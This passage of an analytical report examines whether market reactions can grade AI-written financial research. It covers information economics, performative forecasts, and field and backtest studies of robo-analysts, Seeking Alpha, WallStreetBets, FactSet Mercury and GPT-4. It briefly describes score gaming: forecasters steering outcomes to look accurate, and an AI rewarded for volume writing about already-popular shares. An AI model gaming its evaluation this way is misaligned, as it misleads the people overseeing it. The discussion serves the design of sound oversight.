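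### Why some information stays out of the price

Traders look for errors only if finding them pays. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that this limits how much a price can reveal. In their model, some traders pay to learn something about a share's future return, and the others just watch the price. When the informed traders learn good news, they buy, the price rises, and the others learn part of the news for free. Random changes in the supply of shares keep the others from learning all of it.

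If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for information, because watching the price would work just as well. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and it would be profitable for someone to start paying. The market settles where paying and watching are equally attractive. At that point, as long as some traders pay and others don't, the squared correlation between the price and what the informed traders know is

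1 − (e²ᵃᶜ − 1) / n

where a is how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the part of the return they can learn about divided by the variance of the part they can't. With n = 1 and a × c = 0.1, the result is 0.78. If information becomes ten times cheaper, it rises to 0.98. The amount of random trading doesn't appear in the formula. More noise makes information more profitable, which attracts just enough informed traders to cancel it out.

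For a market score, c is the cost of checking a report. Suppose an AI analyst's mistake raises a small company's share price by 0.8 percent, and a trader can sell $50,000 of the shares before the price corrects. Finding the mistake earns the trader at most $400, which wouldn't pay for the tens of hours that JPMorgan's experts needed to grade one report. Finding the same mistake about a very large company could earn far more, so traders will check AI reports most carefully for the companies that human analysts already examine most carefully.

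AI should make checking easier, which by the formula above makes prices more informative. But Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, finds that a trader whose AI system extracts more from public records has less reason to rely on a private clue, such as a conversation with a supplier, so the trader's orders reveal less of that clue. In Shimao's simulated market, as advanced AI spread, the information that prices added beyond the best public analysis fell by about 13 percent. The information that prices gave an observer with limited tools rose by about 36 percent, because prices now reflected calculations the observer couldn't do.

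A similar difference appears in 58,807 quarterly results from American companies. Adding current market information reduced the squared error of a simple earnings model by 0.60 percent and that of a more sophisticated model by 0.14 percent. Both reductions are small, but the weaker model's was about four times as large.

This is promising for scalable oversight, where the overseer is often weaker than the system it reviews. But much of that help would come from AI traders that read the same filings as the AI analyst. If those traders misread a filing in the same way as the analyst, the price response may well make the mistake look correct.

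### When the overseer acts on the price

A score is useful only if someone acts on it, and acting on a price can make the price less informative. Bond and colleagues give the example of a board deciding whether to replace its chief executive. Replacing a bad executive raises the value of the company, so traders who expect a replacement will pay more for the shares. A middling share price could then mean that the executive is mediocre and will stay, or that the executive is bad and about to leave.

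The same thing could happen to a regulator who withdraws AI analysts after bad price signals. Suppose the shares of a company that sells an AI analyst are worth $85 if the model is adequate and $60 if it is bad, and that withdrawing and replacing the model adds $25. The regulator wants to act only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than $80. Traders will price the shares at $85 both when the model is adequate and they expect no action, and when it is bad and they expect the regulator to replace it. The regulator can't tell from the price which case it is, so any fixed response to $85 would be wrong in one of them.

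The regulator can resolve this problem with evidence of its own. In this example, an inspection that values the company to within $12.50 is enough to separate the two cases. If the possible error is larger, no stable price exists, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown in trading. If it is only slightly smaller than $12.50, the regulator may withdraw adequate models. Market signals therefore reduce the need for direct inspection less than one might hope, even in a model where traders know the truth.

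Banking offers some evidence that prices behave this way. In a study that Bond and colleagues cite, weaker banks' debt rose in price after unexpectedly poor examination ratings, presumably because investors expected supervisors to step in.

Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, point out that intervention can also reduce the incentive to trade on information. Suppose the company's shares trade at $90 and a trader suspects its model is bad. Without a regulator, proving it and selling short would earn $30 a share. If a regulator would replace the model, the same trade earns $5. If the investigation costs $10 a share, the trader won't investigate when the regulator is expected to act, and the regulator loses the signal it relied on.

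The problem is smaller for the companies that an AI analyst writes about. Withdrawing the analyst barely changes what those companies are worth, and Bond and colleagues find that prices stay informative when the intervention doesn't raise the value of the shares. A similar problem could still arise if traders expect the overseer to retract a false report within days, because they then have little reason to trade on it. The price hardly moves, and an overseer who waits for a bad price signal may never retract the report.

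A second market could help interpret the share price, such as one for a contract that pays $1 if the regulator withdraws the AI company's model. A share price of $85 would mean a bad model if the contract trades near $1 and an adequate one if the contract trades near zero. In theory this works even if the regulator's own inspection is poor, as long as everyone can verify whether the regulator acted.

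### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A published forecast can also change the outcome used to grade it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one public forecast will still be correct after people react to it.

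*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a simple formula for a forecast that pulls the outcome toward itself:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original probability

Suppose a share has a 40 percent chance of reaching $120, and a popular AI analyst puts the chance at 80 percent. If α is 0.3, customers who buy on this advice raise the true chance to 52 percent. The forecast is still wrong, but its error has fallen from 40 percentage points to 28 because people followed it.

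Publication can also make advice look worse than it was. If a share trading at $100 is worth $115 and a buy rating lifts the price to $110 on the first day, customers who buy after that earn less than 5 percent when the price reaches $115. The analyst found a gain of 15 percent, but a score measured from the next day's price would leave out most of it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish two ways to get a good score. A forecaster can learn to predict the world as it is, or steer it toward outcomes that are easier to predict. In the extreme case where α is 1, the outcome always follows the forecast. An analyst who gave every share a 100 percent chance of rising would then have a perfect record without knowing anything about the companies.

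Checking that forecasts match observed frequencies doesn't solve this problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who influences outcomes can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in them. With α at 1, if an analyst always answered 50 percent, the predicted event would happen half the time, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose between shares.

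Tests on past data can't measure this influence, because nobody was acting on the forecasts at the time. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) shows that it can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. In one example, an accurate forecaster has a squared error of 0.25 on past data, and a cautious one, whose forecasts are a quarter as large, has an error of 0.81. When people trade on a forecast, their trades push the outcome the other way. At full adoption, the accurate forecaster's error rises to 2.07 and the cautious one's falls to 0.42. The ranking reverses once adoption passes about 44 percent.

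These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size in real markets. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) treats the size of such effects in prediction markets as an open question. An AI analyst with few readers probably has almost no influence on prices, and if so, tests on past data don't have this problem. That assumption is less safe for an AI analyst available to millions of a broker's customers.

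Schmitt also proves that randomising the actions people take on forecasts makes it possible to estimate their effect. The owner of an AI analyst could apply this by publishing a random half of the analyst's reports and sealing the rest. If prices reached the published targets more often than the sealed ones, the difference would estimate the effect of publication. The sealed reports would also provide a record of accuracy that the analyst's readers could not have influenced.

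## Market reactions to AI-written and AI-assisted research

If traders distrust AI analysts, prices should respond only slightly to good AI analysis at first, then drift in the advised direction. Several field studies measured both a first reaction and a later result, which gives some idea of how often this happens.

### Robo-analysts before language models

The longest record comes from robo-analysts, computer programs that produce stock recommendations with limited help from human analysts. Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli (2022), in *Human Versus Machine*, studied about 75,000 reports that seven robo-analyst firms issued over fifteen years. The firms included New Constructs, Minkabu, Rapid Ratings and TheStreet.com, according to InvestmentNews' *Robot analysts best humans on investment picks*. Their programs mostly followed set rules, so the study is better evidence about how investors treat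 automated advice than about what a current AI analyst can do.

LeCompte, in *Robo vs. Traditional Analyst Stock Recommendations*, reports that 32 percent of robo-analysts' year-end ratings were buys and 24 percent were sells, compared with 47 and 6 percent for human analysts. Robo-analysts also revised their ratings about one more time per company each year than human analysts did. They were less likely to revise after an earnings announcement, and tended instead to revise after a company filed its long annual or quarterly report.

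Investors hardly reacted to robo-analysts' recommendations. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Man versus Machine* reports no significant response in short-run tests, and the researchers' published abstract describes the responses as weak. The Irish Times' *Who needs human analysts when you've got robo-analysts?* puts the price response to a human analyst's upgrade at around 3 percent and the response to a robo-analyst's upgrade at barely a tenth of that. Some of the 3 percent was probably a response to earnings news released just before the upgrade, as Altınkılıç and Hansen argued about human analysts in general. Robo-analysts revised their recommendations less often just after such news, so their figure should reflect less of it.

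To measure longer-term value, the researchers built portfolios from each group's buy ratings, updated them daily and adjusted the returns for standard factors. The robo-analysts' portfolios earned abnormal returns of 6.4 to 6.9 percent a year, depending on the factors used, while the human analysts' portfolios earned 1.2 to 1.7 percent. New Constructs (2021), which sells such ratings and so has an interest in the result, quotes a later draft that puts the difference at 4 to 5 percentage points. These figures exclude trading costs, which would probably reduce the robo-analysts' returns more because they changed their ratings more often.

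Robo-analysts gave about four times the share of sell ratings that human analysts did. LeCompte describes abnormal returns near zero for both groups' sell ratings, and the researchers say that stocks the robo-analysts rated a sell did, if anything, better than expected. A process score might well reward the higher share of sell ratings as a sign of independence, but a client who sold those stocks short would have gained nothing.

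The first reaction and the later returns conflict partly because they are measured from different starting points. The portfolios bought a share one day after its rating, so they missed the first day's response, which was large for human analysts and close to zero for robo-analysts. If every buy rating began with an upgrade and lasted a year, adding back the first day would raise the human analysts' return to between 4 and 5 percent, still well below the robo-analysts'. If ratings lasted only six months, the two groups' returns would be about equal. An investor who can't trade before the first-day response should still prefer the robo-analysts' buy ratings, but it is less clear which group found more mispriced shares.

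Coleman and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak first reaction. The recommendations may have little value, few investors may know about them, or those who do may distrust algorithms. The buy portfolios' returns are evidence against the first explanation. Which of the other two is correct matters for a market score, because wider distribution would make more investors aware of the recommendations but wouldn't necessarily reduce distrust.

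The same conflict can arise without automation. *Influence and Predictive Value of Seeking Alpha Articles* (2024) examines recommendations on Seeking Alpha, a website where outside contributors publish stock analysis. Articles with the features of in-depth analysis gave more valuable medium- and long-term advice but seemed to draw a weaker immediate reaction. More accessible articles were more likely to affect trading, and readers seemed to choose which recommendations to follow by features they could see without reading the text.

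### How researchers identified AI articles on Seeking Alpha

Seeking Alpha is a good place to study AI writing because contributors quickly adopted it after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the site then banned it. Two research groups reached seemingly opposite conclusions about this period. Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou studied about 76,000 articles, and *The AI Content Problem*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises their results. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared 57,581 articles with posts on a much rowdier site.

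Both groups had to infer AI use from the writing. Both used GPTZero, a commercial detector, and Bradshaw and colleagues also used the detector Originality.ai. GPTZero combines a trained classifier with measures of how predictable the wording is and how much it varies. For each article, GPTZero gives the probabilities that a human wrote the text, that an AI system wrote it, and that it is a mixture. Hirshleifer and colleagues added the last two probabilities.

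The detector correctly classified 98 percent of a test set made up of 2,000 human texts from before ChatGPT and 17,124 imitations that three language models had written from Wall Street Journal stories. However, a detector that labeled every text "AI" would have been right 90 percent of the time. The result for Seeking Alpha is more reassuring. The average AI probability there was close to zero in November 2022, so the detector raised few false alarms on real articles.

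False alarms make up a larger share of flagged articles when AI articles are rare. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite earlier research that puts the false-alarm rate at 1 percent or less for texts of this length. In late 2023, when the AI share peaked at 13.7 percent, a 1 percent rate would mean that humans wrote about 6 percent of the flagged articles. By the end of 2024, the AI share had fallen to about 3 percent, and humans could have written up to a third of the flagged articles.

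A detector also classifies an article only by its prose. It may flag an article by a contributor who researched the company by hand and asked ChatGPT to polish the wording, and miss one by a contributor who took the whole argument from ChatGPT and rewrote it. The studies therefore compare articles by whether they read like AI writing, which may be only loosely related to who did the analysis.

### Weaker first reactions, better predictions

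Bradshaw and colleagues compared trading in the ten minutes before and after each article appeared. Volume rose by 15.6 percent for human articles and 8.0 percent for AI articles. AI articles also came with smaller price movements and fewer reader comments, and editors were less likely to select them as Editor's Picks. The short window is more convincing here than for a broker's downgrade because Seeking Alpha's editors typically take 10 to 24 hours to review an article, so a contributor can't easily time one to follow a company announcement by a few minutes.

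Among AI-assisted articles, those by contributors with at least eighteen months on the site drew significantly stronger reactions than those by people who joined just after ChatGPT's launch. Experienced contributors may have used the tool better, or they may have had more followers who trusted them. In the second case, part of the market reaction would reflect the author's reputation.

Although each AI article drew less trading, AI writing seems to have helped the market as a whole. Contributors who adopted AI published 33.1 percent more articles than those who didn't, and the share of companies with any coverage on the site rose from roughly 40 to 47 percent. Many of the newly covered companies were small. Shares became 5 to 6 percent more liquid (easier to trade without moving the price), and prices reflected news sooner. A score that averages the reaction per article would miss this benefit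 and could even fall because of it, since a first report on an obscure company probably has few readers.

Hirshleifer and colleagues tested whether an article's tone, measured by counting positive and negative words, predicted the share's abnormal return over the five trading days after publication. For human articles, a tone one standard deviation more favourable predicted a return 0.15 percentage points lower. For AI articles, the relationship was 0.35 percentage points more positive, a statistically significant difference (t = 2.1).

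The paper's introduction describes the 0.35 points as the return that follows a highly bullish AI article, but the detailed results support a weaker claim. The 0.35 points is the difference between the effect of tone in AI articles and its effect in human articles. Within AI articles alone, the effect was about 0.20 points. AI articles of average tone were also followed by returns about 0.33 points lower than those after human articles of average tone, although that estimate is only marginally significant. Taken at face value, this gap nearly cancels the 0.35 points for a bullish article, so an investor who bought after bullish AI articles would have earned about as much as one who bought after equally bullish human articles. The advantage of the AI articles was that their tone helped separate shares that did better from shares that did worse.

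The researchers found no significant reversal in days six to ten and take this as evidence that the tone of AI articles contained real information about the companies. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the estimate for those days is −0.12 points with a standard error of about 0.14, and the usual 95 percent range includes a complete reversal of the 0.35 points. A temporary rise that took two weeks to disappear would be hard to rule out with these data.

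Other results are consistent with the first week's returns. On days with an AI article, a one-standard-deviation increase in private investors' net buying predicted an extra 0.43 percent return over the next five days, compared with 0.05 percent on days with a human article. Readers also disagreed less in their comments after AI articles. But AI articles received 6 to 7 percent fewer comments, which could by itself reduce measured disagreement.

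### How both findings can hold

Bradshaw and colleagues measured how much trading followed an article within minutes, regardless of what it recommended, while Hirshleifer and colleagues measured whether prices moved in the direction of the article's tone, starting the day after publication. If readers ignore a sound article on Monday, Monday's trading volume is low and more of the price move is left for the rest of the week.

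In the weight model, AI articles would then resemble the report that traders trusted too little, and human articles the one they trusted too much. The negative relationship between tone and returns for human articles fits this account, because lower returns would follow if enthusiastic articles pushed prices too high. The relationship could also arise if human contributors became worse at picking shares. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite research that found social media posts less useful for predicting returns after the 2021 trading frenzy over the retailer GameStop.

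The choice of companies probably contributes too. Contributors were 22 percent more likely to use AI when they wrote about a company for the first time in six months, and they used it more for small companies and when there was little news. The prices of such shares tend to respond slowly to new information, whoever supplies it. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing articles on the same share and controlling for recent news, but they couldn't control for everything that leads a contributor to use AI on a particular day.

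AI articles may also seem to contain better predictions only because their opinions are easier to measure. The researchers counted positive and negative words, which may capture the opinion in AI articles accurately because AI prose is uniform. The same count could misclassify a human-written article that is sarcastic or that spends half its length on the case against its own recommendation. Researchers could test this by using a language model to rate each article's actual recommendation.

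### What the AI ban adds

AI adopters' extra output reversed sharply once Seeking Alpha enforced its ban on AI use, which it treated as a form of plagiarism. This makes it more likely that AI had caused the increase, since productive contributors who just happened to like AI would have kept writing at the same pace after the ban.

The ban is much less informative about quality. Hirshleifer and colleagues repeated some of their tests separately for the periods before and after the ban, and the patterns were generally insignificant afterwards. But those tests covered when contributors used AI and how much commenters disagreed, not the prediction of returns. Few AI articles remained after the ban, so false alarms made up a larger share of the articles the detector flagged. Contributors who still used AI also had a reason to disguise it, so the detector may have missed those who disguised it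 best.

The ban also makes the earlier Editor's Picks measure harder to interpret, because editors who regarded AI writing as plagiarism had a reason to pass over such articles even when the analysis was good.

### The opposite pattern on WallStreetBets

WallStreetBets is a Reddit forum where mostly young private investors discuss speculative trades. Posts appear without review, authors can be anonymous, and the reward for posting is attention. Hirshleifer and colleagues applied the same detector to 64,848 posts and comments there. The AI share grew more slowly than on Seeking Alpha, reaching about 7 percent by the end of 2024, and was still rising.

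Members turned to AI after a share had become popular, not when information was scarce. For shares in the top tenth by private investors' net buying over the previous three days, the probability that a message was AI-written was 44 to 55 percent above the forum's average. Comments followed the tone of the original post at least twice as closely when AI had written it. A later version, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026), describes the AI-assisted content on WallStreetBets as emotional and the content on Seeking Alpha as leaning toward analysis and credibility.

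Over the five days after an AI post on WallStreetBets, trading volume and volatility were higher than usual. The odds that the stock would have its best day in a month rose by 18 percent, and the odds of an extreme jump by 44 percent. The tone of the posts had no detectable power to predict returns, yet a grader who used trading volume would have scored them well and scored AI articles on Seeking Alpha poorly.

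The posts may not have caused the extra trading. Members wrote them when buying was already heavy, and a surge in a popular share can easily last another week. This hardly matters for scoring, because an AI system rewarded for volume could learn to write about whatever people are already trading, and it would get the same high score whether or not anyone acted on its posts. Coordinated promotion would make the problem worse, but the problem can occur without it.

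### Mercury and professional analysts

The studies so far concern automated ratings and amateur or semi-professional writers, while *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) examines reports by analysts at brokers. In December 2023 the financial data company FactSet introduced Mercury, an AI system that answers questions using FactSet's databases, draws charts and prepares presentations. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost. The researchers compared how reports that cite FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed. Their sample contains 46,853 report-company pairs, from reports written by 413 teams at 21 brokers between January 2022 and October 2024.

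After the launch, reports that cited FactSet used 26 percent more sources, covered 24 percent more topics and applied 21 percent more analytical methods than before, relative to the change in other reports. These figures are based on counts made by a language model. Analysts were also more likely to publish within three days of an earnings announcement.

Their earnings forecasts became less accurate. The researchers compared each forecast's error with the median error of recent forecasts for the same company, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of those errors. On this scale, accuracy fell by 0.157, or about 1.6 cents a share if the standard deviation is 10 cents. The effect is modest, but it is roughly two-thirds of the decline that an earlier study of fatigue found with each additional forecast an analyst makes in one day.

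Traders also reacted less, with abnormal trading volume from the day before the report to the day after lower by 21 percent of its average. The change in timing probably does not explain this decline, because publishing closer to earnings announcements, when trading is heavy whatever analysts write, would normally raise the figure.

Citing FactSet is only a proxy for using AI, because FactSet also supplies ordinary financial data that an analyst can use without opening Mercury. By the end of FactSet's 2024 financial year, its AI preview programme had a little more than fifty clients. Analysts who cited Bloomberg may have used ChatGPT or their employer's own tool. If analysts are misclassified at random, the measured difference between the groups shrinks, and the true effect of Mercury is larger than the estimate.

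But the mistakes may not be random. The share of reports citing FactSet roughly doubled after the launch, from about 25 to nearly 50 percent, so the later reports may differ in other ways. For instance, analysts could have turned to FactSet more for companies that were becoming harder to forecast. Xue and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing reports from the same analyst and by removing changes that affect every report on a company in a given year. They also repeated the tests with Bloomberg, Refinitiv and Capital IQ instead of FactSet and found no similar change. GPTZero flagged the later FactSet reports as AI text more often, which suggests that at least some of their authors were using AI.

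The study found that the decline in accuracy was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. For the others, it was largely insignificant. The reports also contained more conflicting signals about future earnings after the launch, and reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts. But the signals predicted earnings as well as before. The researchers gave the same information to a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, and its forecasts didn't get worse. They conclude that Mercury supplied good material faster than busy analysts could process it.

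The researchers trained the random forest on a random selection of companies and years, so unlike the analysts, it could learn from results that came after some of the forecasts it was making. This advantage may explain why it was slightly more accurate overall, but it doesn't obviously explain why its accuracy held up for the FactSet reports while the analysts' fell.

By contrast, a study of Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT in 2023 linked access to the tool with more accurate analyst forecasts. Xue and colleagues, who discuss this study, suggest that ChatGPT mainly saved analysts time on routine tasks, while Mercury gave them more to read. Their explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in country, period and method.

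The Mercury study is a reason for overseers to be cautious about process scores as well as market scores. An evaluator who counted sources, topics and methods would have concluded that the reports had improved by a quarter, but traders' behaviour and the forecasts both indicated that they had got worse.

### Separating the AI label from the content

A weak reaction to AI analysis could mean that the analysis is weak or that people distrust its source. The field studies can't fully separate the two, but an experiment can keep the text fixed and change only the stated source. *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) did this with 3,600 American participants in four experiments.

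The first experiment had 1,800 participants, all with some experience investing in shares or funds. They stated what return they expected from the S&P 500 over the next year and then read a forecast of 5 percent, in wording taken from a Goldman Sachs report. One group read that Goldman Sachs analysts had made the forecast, another that the analysts had used AI tools, and a third that an AI model had made it. Participants then stated their expectations again, and the most accurate could win a bonus.

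The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) reports that participants believed the same forecast most when it came from human analysts, less when it came from analysts working with AI, and least when it came from AI alone. In a second experiment, naming ChatGPT instead of an unnamed model didn't make the AI forecasts more credible. In a third, participants read the forecast before learning its source, and the credibility of AI forecasts fell once they knew.

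Participants who knew more about AI responded more to forecasts that involved it, so the discount may shrink as people become familiar with AI. Even now, the discount isn't universal. *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* describes a laboratory experiment, also with money at stake, in which people were more optimistic about the accuracy of machine-learning analysts than of human ones. Neither experiment measured trades, and professional investors, who influence prices more than a typical survey participant does, may judge AI quite differently.

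Distrust of the AI label probably explains less of the field evidence than one might expect. Seeking Alpha's articles didn't carry AI labels, which is why the researchers needed detectors. Some readers could have guessed from the style, but many presumably didn't. The same applies to Mercury, since citing FactSet in a report doesn't reveal that its author used AI. Distrust remains a serious possible explanation for the robo-analyst results, because automation was part of the sales pitch.

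*Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp. The study compares trading and returns after 1,734 Wall Street Journal articles on 158 companies, published between July 2024 and June 2025, about a third of which had an AI-written summary. According to Futurism's *Who asked for this?*, the summaries appeared in a "Key Points" box, and readers learned that AI had written them only if they clicked an icon and opened a menu. A difference in the market's reaction would therefore have more to do with the summary than with attitudes to AI.

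That comparison also has a weakness if the newspaper's editors put summaries on stories they expected to attract more readers. The researchers added an experiment in which business graduate students read articles with or without an AI summary, assigned at random, and then tried to recall them. Random assignment removes the editors' choice, but the experiment measures memory, and a reader can remember an article without trading on it.

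A direct test would combine both approaches. A broker could send clients human and AI reports on similar companies and randomly vary whether each report disclosed its true source. Comparing reactions to labeled and unlabeled AI reports would measure the effect of the label. A score of the AI analyst's work should use only the difference in reactions to unlabeled AI and unlabeled human reports, which would measure the effect of the content.

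### Which reactions agreed with later results

None of these studies matched the market's first reaction to each report with that report's later accuracy, which is the evidence a grader would most want. Only averages for groups of reports are available.

| Evidence | First reaction | Later result | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-analysts' buy ratings (Coleman and colleagues) | Much smaller price response than for human analysts | Higher portfolio returns | No |
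| AI articles on Seeking Alpha (Bradshaw and colleagues; Hirshleifer and colleagues) | Less trading than after human articles | Tone predicted returns better | No |
| AI posts on WallStreetBets (Hirshleifer and colleagues) | More trading and volatility | Tone didn't predict returns | No |
| Reports citing FactSet after Mercury (Xue and colleagues) | Less trading | Less accurate forecasts | Yes |

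Trading volume was consistent with the later result only in the Mercury study. That study used forecast accuracy as its standard while the others used returns, which may matter because an accurate forecast can already be in the price.

Bid-ask spreads, the gaps between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, were a somewhat better guide to quality than volume. A narrower spread usually means dealers worry less about trading with someone who knows more than they do. Spreads narrowed slightly after AI articles on Seeking Alpha and didn't change after AI posts on WallStreetBets, which matches the difference in predictive value. But they also narrowed about half as much after human articles on Seeking Alpha, even though a favourable tone in those articles predicted lower returns. Spreads may therefore help distinguish a useful platform from a useless one but be too imprecise to grade an author.

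Same-day returns are probably the easiest measure to misread. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.7 million questions about shares that users put to a Chinese AI platform in the first half of 2024. The tone of the answers was correlated with the share's abnormal return on the same day, and more strongly when users gave positive feedback. But an AI system that answers in the afternoon may already have access to that morning's price movements. Users may therefore have approved of answers that correctly described the day's price move, which is a different skill from predicting the next one.

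The Mercury study also differs from the others in comparing reports by the same analysts before and after their tools changed, which could explain its result. Clients' trust in the author was roughly the same for both sets of reports. The robo-analyst study compared little-known firms with famous brokers, so reputation may account for much of the difference in first reactions. If that is right, first reactions are better suited to comparing two versions of one AI analyst, published under the same name to the same readers, than to ranking analysts from different companies. One study that identifies AI use by proxy is weak evidence for this, but a vendor could easily test it by alternating versions at random.

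## Tests of models against past and live prices

In a backtest, a researcher gives a model documents from the past, turns its answers into scores, and checks whether the shares with higher scores had higher returns. Nobody traded on the scores, so the test measures how well the model predicts prices, not whether its analysis would influence anyone. It therefore avoids a problem in studies of published research, where readers may ignore a good report because they have never heard of its author.

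An evaluator who tests models against past prices can give them all the same documents, so differences in their scores don't come from covering different companies. The evaluator also doesn't have to wait for results. The main disadvantage is that a model may have learned the results during training.

### GPT-4 and the 90 percent figure

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) ran the best-known early backtest in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*. They collected 159,137 headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024 and asked GPT-4 whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. The version of GPT-4 they used had training data only up to September 2021. For each day, they built a portfolio that held shares with good news and shorted those with bad news.

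They then measured two returns. One is the initial reaction, which for overnight news runs from the previous day's close to the next opening price. The portfolio gained on 93.3 percent of days for overnight news and 88.8 percent for news released during trading hours. The claim that GPT-4 gets about 90 percent of initial reactions right comes from these figures, but they count days on which a whole portfolio gained. Accuracy on single headlines is probably much lower. Shares with good overnight news rose by 1.27 percent on average, and those with bad news fell by 1.79 percent. If such moves have a standard deviation of 5 percent, a good headline would come with a rise about 60 percent of the time and a bad one with a fall about 64 percent of the time. With nearly 200 overnight headlines a day, most of the errors cancel out across the portfolio.

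Nobody could have earned the return from the initial reaction, because the portfolio buys at a price from before the news. That return shows that GPT-4 interprets headlines much as traders do. In the weight model, GPT-4 predicts the immediate move, k × s, so a model could get a perfect score by making the same mistakes as traders.

Predicting the later price drift is a harder test. A trader who took positions at the opening price after overnight news and closed them at the end of the day would have made money on 58 percent of days. Before costs, the trades would have averaged a return of 0.34 percent a day, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.97. Trading costs of 0.05 percent per round trip would have cut the cumulative gain from about 700 percent to just over 300 percent. Most of the profit came from selling short after bad news.

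A score based on drift also misses some correct interpretations of news. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that GPT-4 interpreted earnings reports and clinical trial results correctly, but so did the market, and little drift followed. Insider share sales and presentations at specialist conferences did produce drift. An evaluator who used drift alone would conclude that GPT-4 was better at interpreting news about insider sales than about earnings.

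The backtest ranked the models in roughly the same order as other evidence does, which is encouraging. GPT-3.5 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, an older model called DistilBART-MNLI had 1.26, and most of the simplest models had negative ratios. GPT-4's ratio was 1.3 higher than GPT-3.5's, but each ratio has a standard error of about 0.6 over 32 months, so the difference could be luck unless the two strategies' returns were closely correlated.

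GPT-4's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that traders were adopting language models and competing away the profits, although they call the evidence only suggestive. The first figure covers one quarter and the last covers five months, so their standard errors are about 2 and 1.6, and chance could explain much of the decline. If their explanation is right, a market score could mislead people overseeing an AI analyst, because an unchanged analyst would appear to get worse as its competitors improved.

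### Thirteen models and 45,964 filings

Company filings are longer than headlines and closer to what an AI analyst has to read. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 45,964 quarterly filings from 2001 to 2024. Each model read the section where managers discuss the company's results, typically about 6,500 words long, and returned a score from −1 to 1 predicting how well the share would do.

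The researchers compared only companies whose filings fell on the same trading day. They ranked the companies by score and by that day's return minus the market's, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. If a model ranks five companies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their returns rank them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. The average over all days is the RankIC. A model that guessed at random would score zero.

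The best RankIC for the day of the filing was 0.077. A model with that score would pick the better of two companies that filed on the same day about 52.6 percent of the time. The best result for the following day was 0.057, or about 52 percent. These signals are weak, but investors can use weak signals if they have enough of them. For the best model on this measure, the highest-scoring fifth of companies beat the lowest-scoring fifth by 0.76 percentage points on the filing day.

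The next-day result is more informative about prediction because the filing-day return covers the whole day, including the morning's price moves even when a filing arrives at two in the afternoon. The ranking of models also depends on which day is used. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, beat the smaller Qwen3-8B on filing-day returns whichever information the researchers supplied, but lost to it on next-day returns in four of the five cases. Models specialised in finance did better as a group on filing-day returns but had no reliable advantage on next-day returns.

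The models' input data also affected their scores. Wang and colleagues added a table that ranked each company's revenue, profit, debt and other figures against those of companies filing on the same date. This raised the average RankIC by about 0.01 for both days. Adding analysts' forecasts and recommendations didn't help on average. An evaluator comparing AI analysts would need to give them the same data, or the scores may mostly reflect differences in the data.

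The results imply that Qwen3-32B's RankIC had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across filing dates, roughly four times its average. Even so, about 61 dates would be enough for an expected t-statistic of 2, because each date compares many companies at once. The sample has around 55 usable dates a year, so it should take a little over a year to show that such a model beats guessing, much less time than a portfolio with a modest Sharpe ratio would need.

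It still takes a long time to tell which model is better. The standard error of each model's average is about 0.008, and the filing-day scores of the two best models differ by only 0.001. The study is good evidence that these models extract information relevant to prices from filings, but it does little to establish the exact order of the top models.

### When models disagree about the same text

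Many studies use a language model to measure how optimistic or vague a text is, rather than to forecast returns, and then compare that measurement with prices. An evaluator could do the same with AI-written reports, for instance by having a second model turn each report's argument into a number from −1 to 1.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) tested whether the choice of model affects measurements of the same text. They had seven models from different companies score managers' answers in 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, using identical definitions and scales. Across thirteen measures, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity, one of several aspects of corporate culture they measured.

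Vague definitions explain only part of the disagreement. For one measure, the researchers told the models to count specific items, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the length of the text. The correlation between models on this measure was 0.23, the lowest of all. The models also agreed no more closely when both reported high confidence.

Calls that divided the models didn't lead to more disagreement among analysts, higher trading volume or more volatile prices, so the models' disagreement wasn't a useful sign of which calls were ambiguous. Much of the variation seems to come from the models rather than the texts.

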